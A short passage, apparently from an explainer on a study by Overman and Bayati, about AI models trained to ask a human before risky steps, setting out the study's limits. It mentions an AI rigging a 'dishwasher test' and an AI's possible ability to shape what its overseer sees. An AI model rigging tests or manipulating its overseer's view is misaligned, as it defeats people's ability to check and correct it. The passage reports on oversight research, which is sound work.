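The models learned to tell risky steps from safe ones. But the researchers had decided in advance which steps were risky, and in their scenarios asking and overseeing together always prevented the harm. The simulated human had also trained on the same reward as the AI, over many episodes. A real supervisor would start without that practice, and Overman and Bayati leave tests with people to future work.

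The model also leaves out the AI's reason for rigging the dishwasher test. Both players see the whole state, so the AI has no private knowledge of its own competence. It chooses only whether to ask, and can't affect what H sees when she looks.
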